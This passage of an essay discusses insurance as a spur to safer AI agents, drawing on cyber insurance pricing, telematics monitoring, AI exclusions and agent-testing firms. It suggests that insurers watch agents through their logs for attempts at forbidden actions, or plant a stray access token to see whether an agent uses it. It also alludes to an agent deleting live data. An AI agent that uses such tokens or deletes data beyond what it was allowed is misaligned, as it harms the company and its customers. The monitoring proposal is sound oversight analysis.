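| It charges every company of this size $180,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 |
| It gives the discount to anyone who ticks "human review" on a form | $120,000, after a false answer | $180,000 |

The company hires the engineer only in the first case. The engineer would be worth hiring even if the insurer charged the company another $20,000 for an audit. In the other two cases, insurance makes the company less careful than it would be without cover, because the insurer pays for the accident and hiring the engineer no longer saves the company money.

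Cyber insurance has often looked like the second case. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined the policies and pricing rules that American insurers had filed with state regulators. They found that the size of a company's assets affected its premium more than its security controls did. Similarly, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who insure company directors against lawsuits, and reported in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) that these insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered. An insurer that demands an expensive audit may lose the customer to one that asks only for a form.

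After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require a second proof of identity at login. But applicants could still misstate their security on the application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed on its application to use this control widely, when it used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Cancellation penalizes a false answer, but it may also leave anyone the company has injured with no insurance to collect from.

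Measuring behaviour directly works better. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered to record customers' driving and set their later premiums accordingly. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, they estimated that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. An insurer could similarly use an AI agent's logs to count how often the agent tried something forbidden, or leave a stray access token in a test environment and see whether the agent used it. A company could hardly pass that test without making the agent safer or tightening its permissions, unless it gave the insurer a different set-up from the one it used at work.

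Some insurers are instead excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a company's general liability policy can refuse to pay for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. PocketOS probably could not have claimed under a general liability policy anyway, because the standard wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property. It would have needed cyber or professional liability cover.

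A broad exclusion gives a wealthy company a strong reason to be careful, because it must pay for its own accidents. It gives little reason to a small company that would go bankrupt before paying, and it leaves that company's victim with nothing. A narrow exclusion would do more for safety. If a policy excluded only losses caused by agents with access to tokens that let them delete live data, a company could regain its cover by restricting those tokens.

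AIUC, an American start-up founded in 2025, combines insurance for agents with its own standard and a testing programme. Such businesses may learn quickly from common mistakes that lead to small claims, because the claims will show which controls work, but they will learn much more slowly about disasters that happen once in decades. One fault in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer's audit can also become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, a plaintiff will ask for the auditor's letter if the auditor told a company to restrict its tokens and the company paid the higher premium instead.
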